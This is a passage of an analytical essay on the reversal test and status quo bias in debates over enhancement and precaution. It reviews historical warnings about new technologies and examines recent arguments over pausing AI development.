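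The possibility of catastrophe can also make both directions look bad. Suppose a factory has run a chemical reactor at the same temperature for twenty years. The engineers are sure a slightly different temperature would be better, but they don't know whether it is higher or lower. Moving in the right direction would gain 5, and moving in the wrong one would lose 5. Either move also has a 1% chance of destroying the factory, a loss of 1,000. The ordinary gains and losses cancel, so each move has an expected value of −10. Because the present temperature is the only one they know to be safe, the engineers can reject both moves while agreeing that it is almost certainly not the best.

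This seems to me the best general reply to the reversal test, but it has conditions.

The present value must have a good record, and conditions must not be changing in ways that make the record irrelevant. There must also be real evidence that a small move could be disastrous. A newly engineered virus fits the reactor example much better than a small rise in average intelligence, which fits poorly because people already differ widely in intelligence and societies have long included many people well above the average.

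Bostrom and Ord's other reply is that enhancement could also prevent catastrophes, for example by helping people stop pandemics or notice dangers that nobody yet understands. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of extinction this century without enhancement. Enhancement has a 1% chance of causing extinction itself, but reduces the other risks by a fifth. The total risk then falls to about 8.9%. If enhancement reduced the other risks by only a twentieth, the total would rise to about 10.4%. Bostrom and Ord say that reducing risk "might turn out" to be a strong reason for enhancement. Their argument doesn't support a stronger claim, because cleverer people could also build more dangerous weapons.

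### The poisoned water supply

Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test is meant to address all four explanations at once. It uses their story of the poisoned water supply. Most people would say that everyone should have the permanent gene therapy to offset the brain damage. Most would also say that when the poison is about to vanish years later, it would be absurd to add more poison to stop intelligence from rising above its original level.

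But the result is a population with the therapy and without the poison, just as enhancement would have produced. Bostrom and Ord conclude that anyone who gives both answers has a strong initial reason to support enhancement even if there is no poison. If she opposed enhancement before, she was probably favouring the present level at one moment and non-intervention at another.

Bostrom and Ord consider the objection that people in the story would have had time to get used to the therapy, and reply that this could hardly be decisive. Another objection is that direct enhancement might set a precedent for further enhancement. They answer with a series of poisonings, each followed by a therapy and a recovery, which leaves people far more intelligent than they are today. They ask at which point anyone should have refused the therapy or kept the poison.

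The second answer doesn't settle as much as they suggest, because people give it after they have already paid for the therapy and survived its dangers. Suppose that:

- the brain damage would be a loss of 20;
- the therapy costs 5 in expense, disruption and risk;
- life at the higher level of intelligence is better than life now by 2.

With the poison in the water, people should have the therapy, since 5 is less than 20. When the poison vanishes, they should welcome the rise in intelligence, since it is a gain of 2. But without the poison they should not have the therapy, because they would lose 5 to gain 2. All three judgements are consistent, and none depends on favouring the status quo for its own sake.

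The story can therefore show that a critic does not really think higher intelligence is bad, but it can't show that the gain is worth the danger of getting there, which critics who argue from risk deny. By the time the poison vanishes, the people in the story have also used the therapy for many years, so they know much more about its side effects than people deciding whether to use it for the first time.

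Philosophers have made little use of the double reversal test. Clarke found no published work by a philosopher that applied it, and cites Christian Weidemann's 2009 chapter on the burden of proof in applied ethics as one of the few works that criticise it.

### Choices with no opposite

The simple test requires a quantity that can go up or down. Many disputed technologies do not yet exist, so the amount in use is zero and cannot go any lower. If nobody has released a self-spreading engineered organism, a critic who opposes the first release has no opposite change to consider. For zero to be the best amount, only increases have to be worse, not decreases as well, so it is much less of a coincidence if the current amount is best.

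Supporters can often get round this by asking about the technology's effects. A mosquito engineered to spread through the wild might reduce malaria, and nobody thinks the present amount of malaria is ideal. But a critic can agree that less malaria would be better and still think this way of reducing it is too dangerous. Bostrom and Ord's example avoids the problem by assuming the enhancement is medically safe. Clarke distinguishes the harm that successful enhancement might do from the harm of an attempt that goes wrong, and says opponents have not drawn this distinction explicitly. The reversal test is much better suited to the harm that successful enhancement might do.

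The test is also limited when the proposed change is large, as Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote. Suppose a room is at 18 degrees and the best temperature is 20. Warming it by one degree would be an improvement, but warming it by five would take it to 23, which is further from the best temperature, and cooling it by five would be worse still. Someone can therefore reject both five-degree changes even though the present temperature is not a local optimum. In this simple case, both changes make things worse whenever their size is more than twice the distance to the best value. Similarly, a critic of radical enhancement may have no objection to modest enhancement.

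The present value can also be a true local optimum because of how the quantity enters the comparison. Bostrom and Ord give the example of equality: if someone has average welfare, making her either better or worse off increases inequality. A critic who cares about equality has a good reason to count both changes as bad in that respect, although she still has to weigh the added inequality against the benefits.

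The reversal test also cannot detect a bias toward new technology. Someone who welcomes every new technology will pass, because she always accepts a change in one direction. Hofmann (2020), in *Progress bias versus status quo bias in the ethics of emerging science*, discusses this possible "progress bias" alongside the charge of status quo bias.

Clarke argues that Bostrom and Ord should change their description of the test and make clearer what the burden of proof demands. He also argues that critics can meet the burden in a way that Bostrom and Ord overlook, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they think. Their wording does leave the burden unclear. They ask the critic to explain why the present position "cannot be improved" by changing the quantity, but a critic who cites risk or transition costs can accept that it could be. It would be better to ask why she expects both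 proposed changes to do more harm than good.

### Whether the burden of proof is fair

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann rejects the test more completely. In *If and Then* (2007), he criticises a habit of treating remote technologies as if they were about to arrive and then demanding an ethical response. He thinks Bostrom and Ord offer a false choice between believing that human nature is already at its best and endorsing enhancement. He also accuses them of reversing the burden of proof. People who want action on global warming have to produce evidence that it is happening, but Bostrom and Ord ask people who decline to prepare for enhancement to prove that they are not biased. Nordmann compares this to creationists demanding absolute proof from biologists.

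The complaint about a false choice is unfair, because Bostrom and Ord allow people to defend the status quo by citing risk or transition costs, neither of which requires a perfect human nature. Nordmann himself says the complaint does not apply straightforwardly to the double reversal test. Clarke answers the comparison with creationism by noting that creationists try to escape a burden of proof, while Bostrom and Ord try to place one on their opponents. Biologists also have overwhelming evidence for evolution, and opponents of enhancement have nothing comparable.

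Nordmann has a stronger argument about who has to answer the reversal test. A person who says that enhancement is too remote to be worth discussing has not claimed that its consequences would be bad, so the test does not apply to her. It applies only to someone who judges both that more of a trait would be worse and that less would be worse. It is reasonable to ask that person for reasons, but supporters of enhancement still have to show that the technology is possible and that its benefits are likely.

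His other objection is that human traits are not separate quantities that somebody can improve one at a time. This can explain why a trait's current level might be close to the best one. A car's designer matches the engine to the brakes and other parts, so changing only the engine may make the car worse, whether the new one is stronger or weaker. If intelligence works well only alongside patience, sympathy and existing institutions, raising it alone could do harm. But a critic who uses this reply has to say what the other parts are and why they would not adapt. Nobody designed people as carefully as engineers design cars, and schools have raised some mental abilities without obviously upsetting the rest.

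### Valuing what already exists

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen offered a different kind of reason for keeping things as they are. He held that people have reason to preserve existing valuable things, even when they could replace them with something equally good or better. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, illustrates this with the biblical story of Job, whose children die and who later has ten more. Job should not see the second family as making up for the loss of the first, even if the new children are just as good. Cohen thought that works of art, institutions and cultures deserve a similar attitude.

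If Cohen is right, a critic of enhancement can answer the reversal test by saying that either raising or lowering intelligence would damage existing ways of life worth keeping. She does not need to claim that the present level is best. Nebel calls this a partial rescue, because the critic's reason may be weaker than the reasons for enhancement.

The argument applies only to existing things that are valuable in themselves. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to switch British traffic to the right-hand side of the road without any accidents, expense or confusion. Many people would then see no reason to prefer the left. Driving on the left is only a convention and lacks the value that Job's children had in themselves.

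Cohen denied that the reversal test applied to his view, because the test is about consequences and his claim was about how to treat valuable things. Other philosophers suspected that his view itself expressed status quo bias. Nebel shares the suspicion but does not consider it an objection, since he thinks this bias is sometimes rational. Much of his disagreement with Bostrom and Ord is about words, because they count a preference as status quo bias only if it is irrational. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) tries to avoid the dispute by arguing that certain features of a thing directly justify conserving it, so the justification does not rely on the thing being part of the status quo.

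Beckstein (2014), in *Die Befangenheit zugunsten des Status quo in der Bioethik*, looks to conservative philosophy for reasons why many Germans prefer conventional farming to genetically improved crops. Cohen's principle could support some of these reasons. A landscape of small farms may be worth keeping even if something slightly more productive could replace it. The principle gives much less support to keeping a particular variety of wheat that nobody values except as food.

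Under Cohen's principle, the loss of humanity would be bad even if something better took its place, so a critic of a potentially catastrophic technology can use the principle against anyone who would welcome such a replacement. But existing people are also valuable, and many will die of diseases that a new technology might cure. Nebel notes that keeping the status quo can destroy valuable things, in which case the principle may favour change. He also says that the principle gives no reason to preserve injustice or harm, and warns that people may use it to rationalise a preference they would have had anyway. A useful check, based on his account of status quo bias, is whether the critic would still prefer the present arrangement if she learned that it was not the present one. Cohen's followers may legitimately answer no, so they have to show instead that what they want to keep is worth keeping.

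### The speed of development

The reversal test can be applied to the speed at which a technology is developed, even though a technology that does not yet exist has no opposite. A risk critic who thinks that faster development would be worse passes the test if she also thinks that slower development would be better. She doesn't need to explain why the present speed is best, because she doesn't believe that it is. She may still be wrong, for instance because a delay would cause more deaths than it prevented, but that is a disagreement about consequences and not a sign of status quo bias.

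Someone who thinks that both faster and slower development would be worse should give a reason. This person is more likely to be a defender of the present pace than a critic of the technology. A company director, for example, might argue against slowing down because each month of delay means more deaths. She then needs to explain why the company shouldn't spend twice as much to finish sooner. She might answer that safety testers can only just keep up, so going faster would mean skipping tests, while going slower would leave the testers idle. That is a good answer if someone has actually set the pace to match the testing. She might also fear that a less careful rival would overtake the company if it slowed down, but that doesn't explain why going faster would be worse.

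Some middle speed is plausibly best. In Bostrom's model of delay, the best waiting time was often longer than zero but still limited. This shows only that a best speed exists somewhere between the extremes. The present speed depends on what investors expect to earn, how many skilled people are available and what rivals are doing. None of these people is looking for the speed that would be best for society, so it would be a coincidence if the present speed were the best one.

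The size of the change also matters. Someone who opposes both halving and doubling the speed may think that each goes too far, so a better test is to ask her about speeds 10% faster and 10% slower. And if development is accelerating, someone would have to restrain it to keep it at today's speed.

The double reversal test can help when answers to the simple test are vague. Suppose a fire at a factory that makes essential parts will slow research by a third, and a government can restore the old speed with a subsidy. Later the factory reopens, and research will go faster than it did before the fire unless the government ends the subsidy. Someone who believes the old speed was best should want the government to pay the subsidy and then end it when the factory reopens, unless starting or stopping it would cost too much. Someone who would keep paying seems to think that faster is better. A risk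 critic who would never have paid the subsidy can accept the slowdown, which matches her answer to the simple test.

The result of the test can depend on which quantity it is applied to. Suppose a critic wants to halt a technology at its present stage but keep the versions already in use. She passes the test for speed, because she wants development to slow to a stop. But she thinks the technology would be worse if it were either more or less advanced, so she has to explain why the present level is the right place to stop. She can answer, as the engineers did about their reactor, that people have experience with the present versions and none with the next. The strength of that answer depends on her evidence that the next step could be disastrous.

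## How past warnings about new technologies turned out

Critics who expect the next step in a technology to be disastrous can cite plenty of earlier warnings that proved right, and their opponents can cite plenty that proved wrong. Learning how reliable warnings are in general would require counting four kinds of case, and the historical record is much better for some of them than for others.

| | Serious harm followed | No serious harm followed |
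|---|---|---|
| Somebody gave a warning | Well recorded, because there are victims, lawsuits and inquiries | Patchily recorded, and a mixture of false alarms and harms that precautions prevented |
| Nobody gave a warning | Recorded once somebody traces the harm to its cause | Hardly recorded, though most new products probably belong here |

Suppose 20 out of 1,000 new products cause serious harm, and people warned about 18 of those 20 and 98 of the 980 harmless ones. A historian who studies only the disasters will find that people had warned about 90% of them. But only 18 of the 116 warnings, or about 16%, were right. That rate might still justify a precaution against a large harm if the precaution had only minor drawbacks, but it would rarely justify a ban.

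### Reviews of alleged false alarms

The best-known collection of past warnings, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), covers 14 hazards that governments had once regarded as harmless. The editors also asked industry representatives for cases where precaution had turned out to be unnecessary. The representatives pointed to the American Council on Science and Health's 1998 list of about 25, *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, but did not accept an invitation to write up the strongest half dozen, so the book contains no false alarms.

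Many contributors to *Late lessons from early warnings* had taken part in the events they described. Joe Farman, who wrote about the ozone layer, had discovered the hole in it. The editors were open about this, and it doesn't make the histories wrong, but readers can't tell from 14 such histories how often warnings are mistaken. Maynard, who reviewed the book, thought some of the cases clearly showed that people should have paid more attention to early warnings, but found others less clear.

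Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, tried to fill the gap. They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", interviewed experts, and collected 88 alleged false alarms. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and scientists later had at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the activity did not pose it. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the agency's second volume, list a verdict on every case:

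| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

In 1977, the US government required warning labels on saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later concluded that the mechanism behind those cancers doesn't apply to people. American regulators were also slow to approve food irradiation, despite good evidence that irradiated food was safe. In 1971, officials had farmers plant extra maize because they expected a plant disease to ruin the harvest again, but it didn't.

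The swine flu warning did the most harm of the four. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and one died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population and said that people should "gamble on the side of caution". The epidemic never came, but about 40 million Americans had the vaccine before reports of a rare nerve disease among them ended the programme. By mid-December, officials knew of 107 cases of the nerve disease and six deaths.

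Hansen and Tickner think the decision was not obviously wrong, even with hindsight, because the strain might have killed millions. That seems right about the decision to make the vaccine. But one adviser had suggested stockpiling it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, and the committee never properly discussed his idea. Officials feared that distribution would then take too long. A stockpile would have protected people less well against a fast epidemic, but it would have spared them the side effects of a vaccine they turned out not to need.

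### What the count leaves out

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with warnings that people wrongly ignored. The figure of 4 false alarms in 88 cases doesn't support this. Only 32 of the cases have a settled verdict on whether the suspected risk existed. It did in 28 and didn't in 4, so one in eight of the settled cases was a false alarm. If all 32 unsettled cases turned out to be harmless, and regulators had acted on each, false alarms would outnumber real risks by 36 to 28.

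Unsettled verdicts are likely because scientists can rarely show with confidence that something is harmless. Hansen and Tickner mention that the international agency that classifies causes of cancer had put just one substance in its category of "probably not carcinogenic". Yet Cox (2007) argues in *Regulatory False Positives* that the researchers accepted much weaker evidence that a risk was real. He objects that they treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values, and statistical associations as proven causes. He says people could classify even a nonexistent risk as real by such criteria, which may explain why the researchers found so few false alarms.

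The Scientific Alliance, a campaign group, complained in an article for the Cambridge Network that the review counts a false alarm only if regulators acted on it. The group wrongly said that the review treats the MMR vaccine as an unsettled case, but its complaint about the definition is good. In Britain, many parents refused the vaccine after a small study in 1998 suggested a link with autism. This was certainly a false alarm, but the definition excludes it because health agencies went on recommending the vaccine.

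The response to a real risk can also do more harm than good. The insecticide DDT appears in the list as a real risk, and it did damage wildlife, but that doesn't settle whether a country with a lot of malaria should have stopped using it. American regulators avoided this problem with nitrites, which can form cancer-causing compounds but also prevent botulism. They ordered producers to use less nitrite and to add a form of vitamin C. Within about twenty years, the amount left in cured meat fell to a fifth of its earlier level.

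The main weakness is the sample. Most of the 88 cases came from a few books, several of them by critics of regulation, so the result mainly shows how well those critics' allegations stood up. Learning how often precaution goes wrong would require a different sample. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener, who compared American and European regulation, makes the general point that describing a forest requires examining a representative sample of its trees.

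The sociologist Allan Mazur checked the warnings in 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971, as Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reports. The cases came from a 1977 book by Edward Lawless, who chose them long before Mazur judged how they had turned out, so neither side could pick its favourite examples. Mazur found that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not. Warnings were more often right when they came from ordinary research at a recognised institution than when they came from officials or campaigners. The amount of news coverage made no difference to how often they were right.

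Mazur's sample has only 31 cases, so the true share of valid warnings could easily be 40% or 75%, and it includes only fears that became famous. Still, Mazur's 58% is a better guide to how often a publicised health warning was right than Hansen and Tickner's 4 in 88.

### Asbestos

In 1898, Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust had sharp, jagged particles and that workers who breathed it had suffered injuries. In 1998, the British government decided to ban white asbestos, the last common type. By then, according to the European Environment Agency, asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year in the United Kingdom. The agency expected past exposure to cause another 250,000 to 400,000 cancers in western Europe over the following 35 years.

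Governments took some action on asbestos during the century before the British ban. Britain introduced rules on factory dust in 1931, for example. But the epidemiologist Richard Doll published strong evidence of a link with lung cancer in 1955, and doctors in South Africa connected asbestos with mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, in 1960. The strongest part of the case against the authorities is that nearly four more decades passed before Britain banned it.

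Asbestos is a poor precedent for assuming the worst about something entirely new. Deane had evidence of injured workers and a plausible explanation of how the dust hurt them, so her warning would have met any reasonable standard of evidence. Her evidence also supported measures far short of a ban, such as controlling dust and studying workers' health. The agency contrasts asbestos with the London cholera outbreak of 1854, when the physician John Snow traced deaths to a water pump and had its handle removed the next day. Most experts rejected his theory, but removing the handle would have caused only some inconvenience if he had been wrong. Asbestos was a useful, profitable material whose victims often fell ill decades later, so delay was much more tempting.

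### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone some of these experiments. They worried about giving bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and about inserting DNA from tumour-causing viruses.

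About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most genetic engineering research could resume. Experiments that seemed riskier would require stricter precautions, and some would use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. The most dangerous experiments would have to wait. The US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into detailed rules in June 1976 and began relaxing them a few years later, as evidence of safety grew. By 1982, patients could buy human insulin made by modified bacteria.

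The general pause lasted about seven months. By its end, scientists had agreed which experiments worried them and what would make the others acceptable, though nobody had dealt with every contingency.

No epidemic followed, which could mean that the precautions worked or that there was little to fear. James Watson, who had signed the letter, later thought the pause was a mistake. Researchers at the National Institutes of Health tested one fear by feeding mice bacteria that carried the DNA of a mouse virus, and reported in 1979 that the mice did not become infected. So at least one danger seems to have been much smaller than people had feared. Scientists could not have known this in 1974, and a few months' delay was a small sacrifice for finding out how to proceed.

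The pause was also unusually easy to arrange because few laboratories could do the work, most depended on public money, and companies had hardly begun to invest. A pause in a field with thousands of competing firms would need much stronger enforcement.

### The nuclear closures after Fukushima

After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi power station in March 2011, Japan gradually shut down all its other reactors, and most stayed closed for years. Utilities burned imported fossil fuels instead, and electricity prices rose by up to 38% in some regions. Prices rose more in regions that had relied heavily on nuclear power. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi compared these regions with others. They found that where electricity became more expensive, people used less of it and more of them died in very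 cold weather.

Neidell and his co-authors estimated that the closures caused at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities, which have about 28% of Japan's population. If the rest of the country was similar, the total was roughly 4,600. The evacuation around the plant led to about 1,232 deaths, and few if any people had died from radiation. The researchers concluded that the closures had probably killed more people than the accident.

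One objection is that prices changed while the government was also urging people to save electricity. Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka, in *Energy Saving May Kill* (2023), found that these campaigns increased deaths, especially in very hot weather, and that the campaigns, rather than prices, caused most of the fall in electricity use. This casts doubt on the exact mechanism Neidell and his co-authors proposed, but it doesn't make the closures look safer, because the government launched the campaigns to deal with the shortage the closures had caused. Neither estimate includes the effects of extra air pollution.

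A more serious objection is that the comparison uses an accident that had already happened, which no closure could undo. The benefit of closing the other reactors was a lower chance of another accident. If that accident had killed about as many people as the first, the closures would have caused more deaths than they prevented, even if the accident had been certain to happen without them. If it had killed 100,000, the closures would have saved lives on balance only if they lowered its probability over those four years by at least 4.6 percentage points. An accident also does harm beyond the deaths it causes. After the first one, more than 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

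Even so, a several per cent chance of such a deadly accident seems high. The government could also have inspected the reactors and reopened the safest ones sooner, or helped poor households with heating. The closures are good evidence that a precaution can kill people even when it guards against a real danger.

### Bill Joy's forecast

Bill Joy, a computer scientist and co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* in April 2000. He feared that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could destroy humanity, because their products might copy themselves and spread out of control. Nuclear weapons require the resources of a state, but he thought small groups or even individuals might be able to use these technologies. He wanted people to give up the most dangerous research.

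Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, answered that Joy had extended technical trends into the future without accounting for society. Forecasters had often made this mistake. In 1974, nuclear experts predicted that the United States would have some 4,000 nuclear plants by the end of the century, but it had about 100. Thomas Malthus had made the same mistake about another self-replicating threat, humanity. His calculations implied that the population would be 256 times as large by 2000, but it grew about sixfold. Exaggerated fears can also do harm, and Brown and Duguid say Malthus's fears helped to justify harsh treatment of the poor.

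They expected several things to slow these technologies. Protests and regulation had already slowed genetically modified crops. Molecular machines existed only as designs and simulations. Anything that copies itself needs a suitable environment, which people can often change. As for robots, they wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from matching the language, learning and common sense of a five-year-old. At a robotics conference in 2000, experts rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace humans at zero on a scale of zero to five.

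More than 25 years later, nobody has built the self-copying molecular machines that Joy feared, and no engineered organism is known to have caused a global catastrophe. Brown and Duguid were right that nanotechnology was much further off than the excitement suggested, but wrong about how long machines would struggle with language. Computers now converse fluently and write software, which largely removes one of Brown and Duguid's main reasons for dismissing the danger from intelligent machines. Their argument that laws and institutions can restrain a technology still stands, since it doesn't depend on machines being incompetent.

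Joy's forecast can't be scored yet, because he expected computers powerful enough for intelligent robots by about 2030 and his warning was about the decades after that. The 26 safe years so far are only weak evidence against it. Suppose one person believes that these technologies carry a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, while another puts it at 0.01%. The chance of 26 safe years is about 77% on the first view and nearly 100% on the second, so someone who began by thinking the two views equally likely should now give the more alarming one a probability of about 44%.

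### Harms that never happened

When a precaution works, the warning that prompted it can look like a false alarm. Suppose that half of 100 warnings are true, and that governments prevent the harm in 40 of those 50 cases. Serious harm then follows only 10 of the warnings, and a historian who counts only those 10 as true will conclude that 90% were false.

The year 2000 computer problem arose because programmers had long stored years as two digits, so many computers would have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Companies and governments around the world spent about $300 billion or more on repairs, and very little went wrong when the date arrived. The European Environment Agency lists the problem as a possible false alarm, while Brown and Duguid cite it as a harm that society prevented.

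The best evidence on whether the Y2K bug required so much preparation comes from countries and organisations that spent far less on it. The economist John Quiggin pointed out in a 2005 article that they also had few serious failures, which suggests that much of the spending elsewhere was unnecessary. But this doesn't show that the problem was imaginary, because some of them relied on software that large suppliers had already repaired, or could fix minor faults as they appeared.

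Comparing countries that took a precaution with countries that did not can show that the precaution was worthwhile. In the early 1960s, the US Food and Drug Administration delayed approving the sedative thalidomide while it asked for more evidence of safety. Elsewhere, doctors gave the drug to pregnant women, and about 10,000 children were born with severe defects. If every country had waited as the United States did, critics might now cite thalidomide as a useful drug that timid officials had kept from patients.

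These comparisons can also reveal benefits lost through delay, but few researchers look for them. The European Environment Agency says that the costs of prevention are usually tangible, while those of failing to act are harder to see. Money spent on safety equipment fits that description, but the harm from a delayed treatment doesn't, because the patients who would have benefited don't know who they are. Food irradiation is an example of a delayed benefit. Hansen and Tickner cite an estimate that foodborne diseases cost the United States up to $5.3 billion a year, and another that irradiating a tenth of its poultry would save up to $50 million. They add that better hygiene might have achieved the same result, so the loss is uncertain.

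### Catastrophes without a precedent

These difficulties are manageable for ordinary harms, because many countries and companies face the same hazard and respond differently, and people survive to compare the results. The record is good enough to show that warnings based on observed injuries deserve early attention, that authorities have sometimes delayed for decades after good evidence appeared, and that precautions can themselves cause deaths. It doesn't reliably show how often warnings are right, because the answer varies so much with how researchers choose the cases.

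A global catastrophe offers no such comparison, because there is no second Earth where people ignored the warning. A clean record also doesn't rule out much. If humanity had introduced 100 powerful technologies and survived them all, and these were a fair sample of what is to come, the result would still be consistent with a risk of up to about 3% from each new one. A 3% chance of extinction would be enormous, but we could not distinguish it from zero using the record. The record is even weaker evidence because only survivors can consult it, as Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out about particle colliders.

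History can still help in estimating parts of the risk of a feared catastrophe. In 1978, smallpox escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed a photographer who worked in the building. Anyone assessing research on engineered viruses should use that accident and others like it as evidence of how often dangerous viruses get out. These accidents are much weaker evidence of how far a virus that has never existed would spread, or how many people it would kill.

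## When the charge of status quo bias against risk critics is fair

We can't tell from past warnings how dangerous an unprecedented technology is, so people who disagree about it often try to explain away each other's opinions. Supporters of new technology commonly accuse critics of being attached to the world as it is.

### The charge and the replies

The best-known recent attack on precaution is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. He lists the precautionary principle among his enemies and says it would have prevented nearly all progress since people learned to use fire. He believes AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and much else, so he regards slowing it down as a form of murder. Andreessen never uses the words "status quo bias". He says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, but he also says the people who hold these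 ideas suffer from *ressentiment*, which he describes as a mixture of resentment, bitterness and rage.

In *The Coward's Epistemology*, Chip J (2026) comes closer to the charge of status quo bias. He calls precaution "a bias dressed as caution" and says it turns loss aversion into law. His main example is Golden Rice, engineered to contain beta-carotene, a source of vitamin A. According to Chip J, vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, yet regulators in several Asian countries delayed or blocked the rice because of ecological harms that nobody had observed. He argues that they gave infinite weight to the speculative harm and none to the existing one.

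Other writers make similar charges about AI. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt the construction of data centres in the United States. In *The problem with pausing data centers*, Koopman and Frazier describe the belief behind it as being that the only way forward is to "preserve the status quo". The forum post *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* addresses people who say they like technology in general but make an exception for AI. It argues that AI threatens the world people alive today grew up in, just as farming threatened the world of hunter-gatherers.

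Some risk critics reject the charge. The economist John Quiggin (2023) replied to Andreessen that precaution, sensibly understood, puts the burden of proof on innovators in some fields but not others. Most people want this for new medicines, but few want it for new restaurant menus. Quiggin would like to slow AI development if possible, but he denies being a pessimist about technology and calls solar power the best single example in favour of optimism. Marcus, in *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, also calls himself a techno-optimist. He thinks optimism means working for a good future rather than declaring it inevitable.

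These replies show that a person can welcome most new technologies and still fear one of them. But someone who welcomes solar panels may judge another technology by an unfair standard, so the replies don't settle whether a particular fear is reasonable.

### Motive, argument and conclusion

People who make the charge often combine three claims:

1. The critic's motive is bias.
2. Her argument has a gap that bias would explain.
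3. Her conclusion is false.

The claim that an argument leaves something out is the only part of the charge that readers can test by examining the argument itself. For example, if a critic of Golden Rice lists several ways it might harm wild plants but never mentions children who go blind from vitamin A deficiency, readers can see the omission without knowing anything about the critic.

An omission in a regulator's report can't by itself identify her motive, because different motives can produce the same omission. Chip J blames loss aversion, but he also says that regulators gain status, funding and career advancement by finding dangers. A regulator who blocks a product to protect her career isn't showing status quo bias, even if her report omits the same things that a colleague who dislikes change would omit. Identifying her motive would take other evidence, such as how she has judged similar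 technologies in the past. Even careful experiments reveal status quo bias only in groups, and Bostrom and Ord, who think the bias is widespread, concede that "it is hard to prove irrationality or bias".

A biased motive does not make a conclusion false. Suppose a man opposes every change in his town. When he says that a new bridge is unsafe, his neighbours learn nothing about the bridge, because he would have said so anyway. They should keep whatever view they had before he spoke, and not conclude that the bridge is safe. If he adds that one of its supports is cracked, they can go and look, and his dislike of change won't affect what they find.

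So evidence of bias is a reason to discount a person's opinion, but not her arguments for it. However, a voter who can't follow a technical argument about viruses has to rely on experts, so she has good reason to care whether they are biased. She would then need to consider the motives on both sides, including those of anyone who stands to profit from the technology.

Quiggin points out that Andreessen hopes to make a lot of money from AI, and attributes his enthusiasm for nuclear power to confirmation bias and right-wing politics. That explanation is no better founded than Andreessen's talk of *ressentiment*. Quiggin's much better argument is that new reactors had barely kept pace with closures, while the world was adding about 400 gigawatts of solar capacity a year, almost as much as the total capacity of all nuclear plants. Readers can check those figures whatever they think of either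 man, and they can object that a gigawatt of solar panels produces much less electricity in a year than a gigawatt of reactors.

Andreessen also claims that people invented the precautionary principle to stop civilian nuclear power. That fits poorly with Stirling's account, in which the principle grew out of broader efforts to protect the environment. Even if opponents of nuclear power had invented it, it might still be a good rule.

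People can argue against precaution without discussing anybody's motives. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht accepts, for the sake of argument, the risks as supporters of an AI pause see them. He then says that a pause would probably undermine progress towards safe AI, and that a failed campaign for one would leave the politics of AI much worse off. He calls the supporters Luddites in passing, but his argument would be the same without the word. Likewise, Andreessen's claim that delay can lead to deaths doesn't depend on his theory about why people disagree with him. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) was right to criticize his list of enemies.

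### Preferring the present and predicting it

Koopman and Frazier say that supporters of the data centre bill want to preserve the status quo. They are right in the sense that the bill would keep computing capacity close to its present level. But companies are building more data centres and will continue unless somebody stops them. If "status quo" means what will happen if nobody intervenes, then halting construction departs from the status quo, which Koopman and Frazier are defending.

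Some critics want changes far more radical than a pause. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have called for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, but Bostrom notes that they seem to want people to build superintelligence eventually, and that they suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help. Bostrom and Ord devised the reversal test to answer people who oppose raising human intelligence, but Yudkowsky and Soares want to raise it. Their proposal may be bad, but status quo bias is a poor explanation for it.

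A critic may also want the present to continue without expecting it to. Haggstrom, who rejects Bostrom's case for building superintelligence fairly soon, writes that he is 58 and wonders about his chances of reaching 65 before an AI apocalypse kills him. He may be badly wrong about the danger, but he doesn't assume that the next few years will resemble the last few.

Some people who dismiss such forecasts do seem to assume this. In 2023, more than 31,000 people signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Koopman and Frazier observe that nobody paused and that "the catastrophe never came". They conclude that the supporters of a pause have been wrong six times, once for each six months since the letter. But they cite no forecast that disaster would come within any of those periods. An action can also be reckless even if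 it turns out well, as when a drunk driver gets home safely.

Three years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence against a critic who saw a 5% chance of one each year, since her estimate implies a probability of about 86% for three such years. They are even weaker evidence if she worried mainly about later, more capable systems. They would be strong evidence against someone who had predicted almost certain disaster by 2026. Koopman and Frazier were also describing the record up to the spring of 2026, and such a record can change within months.

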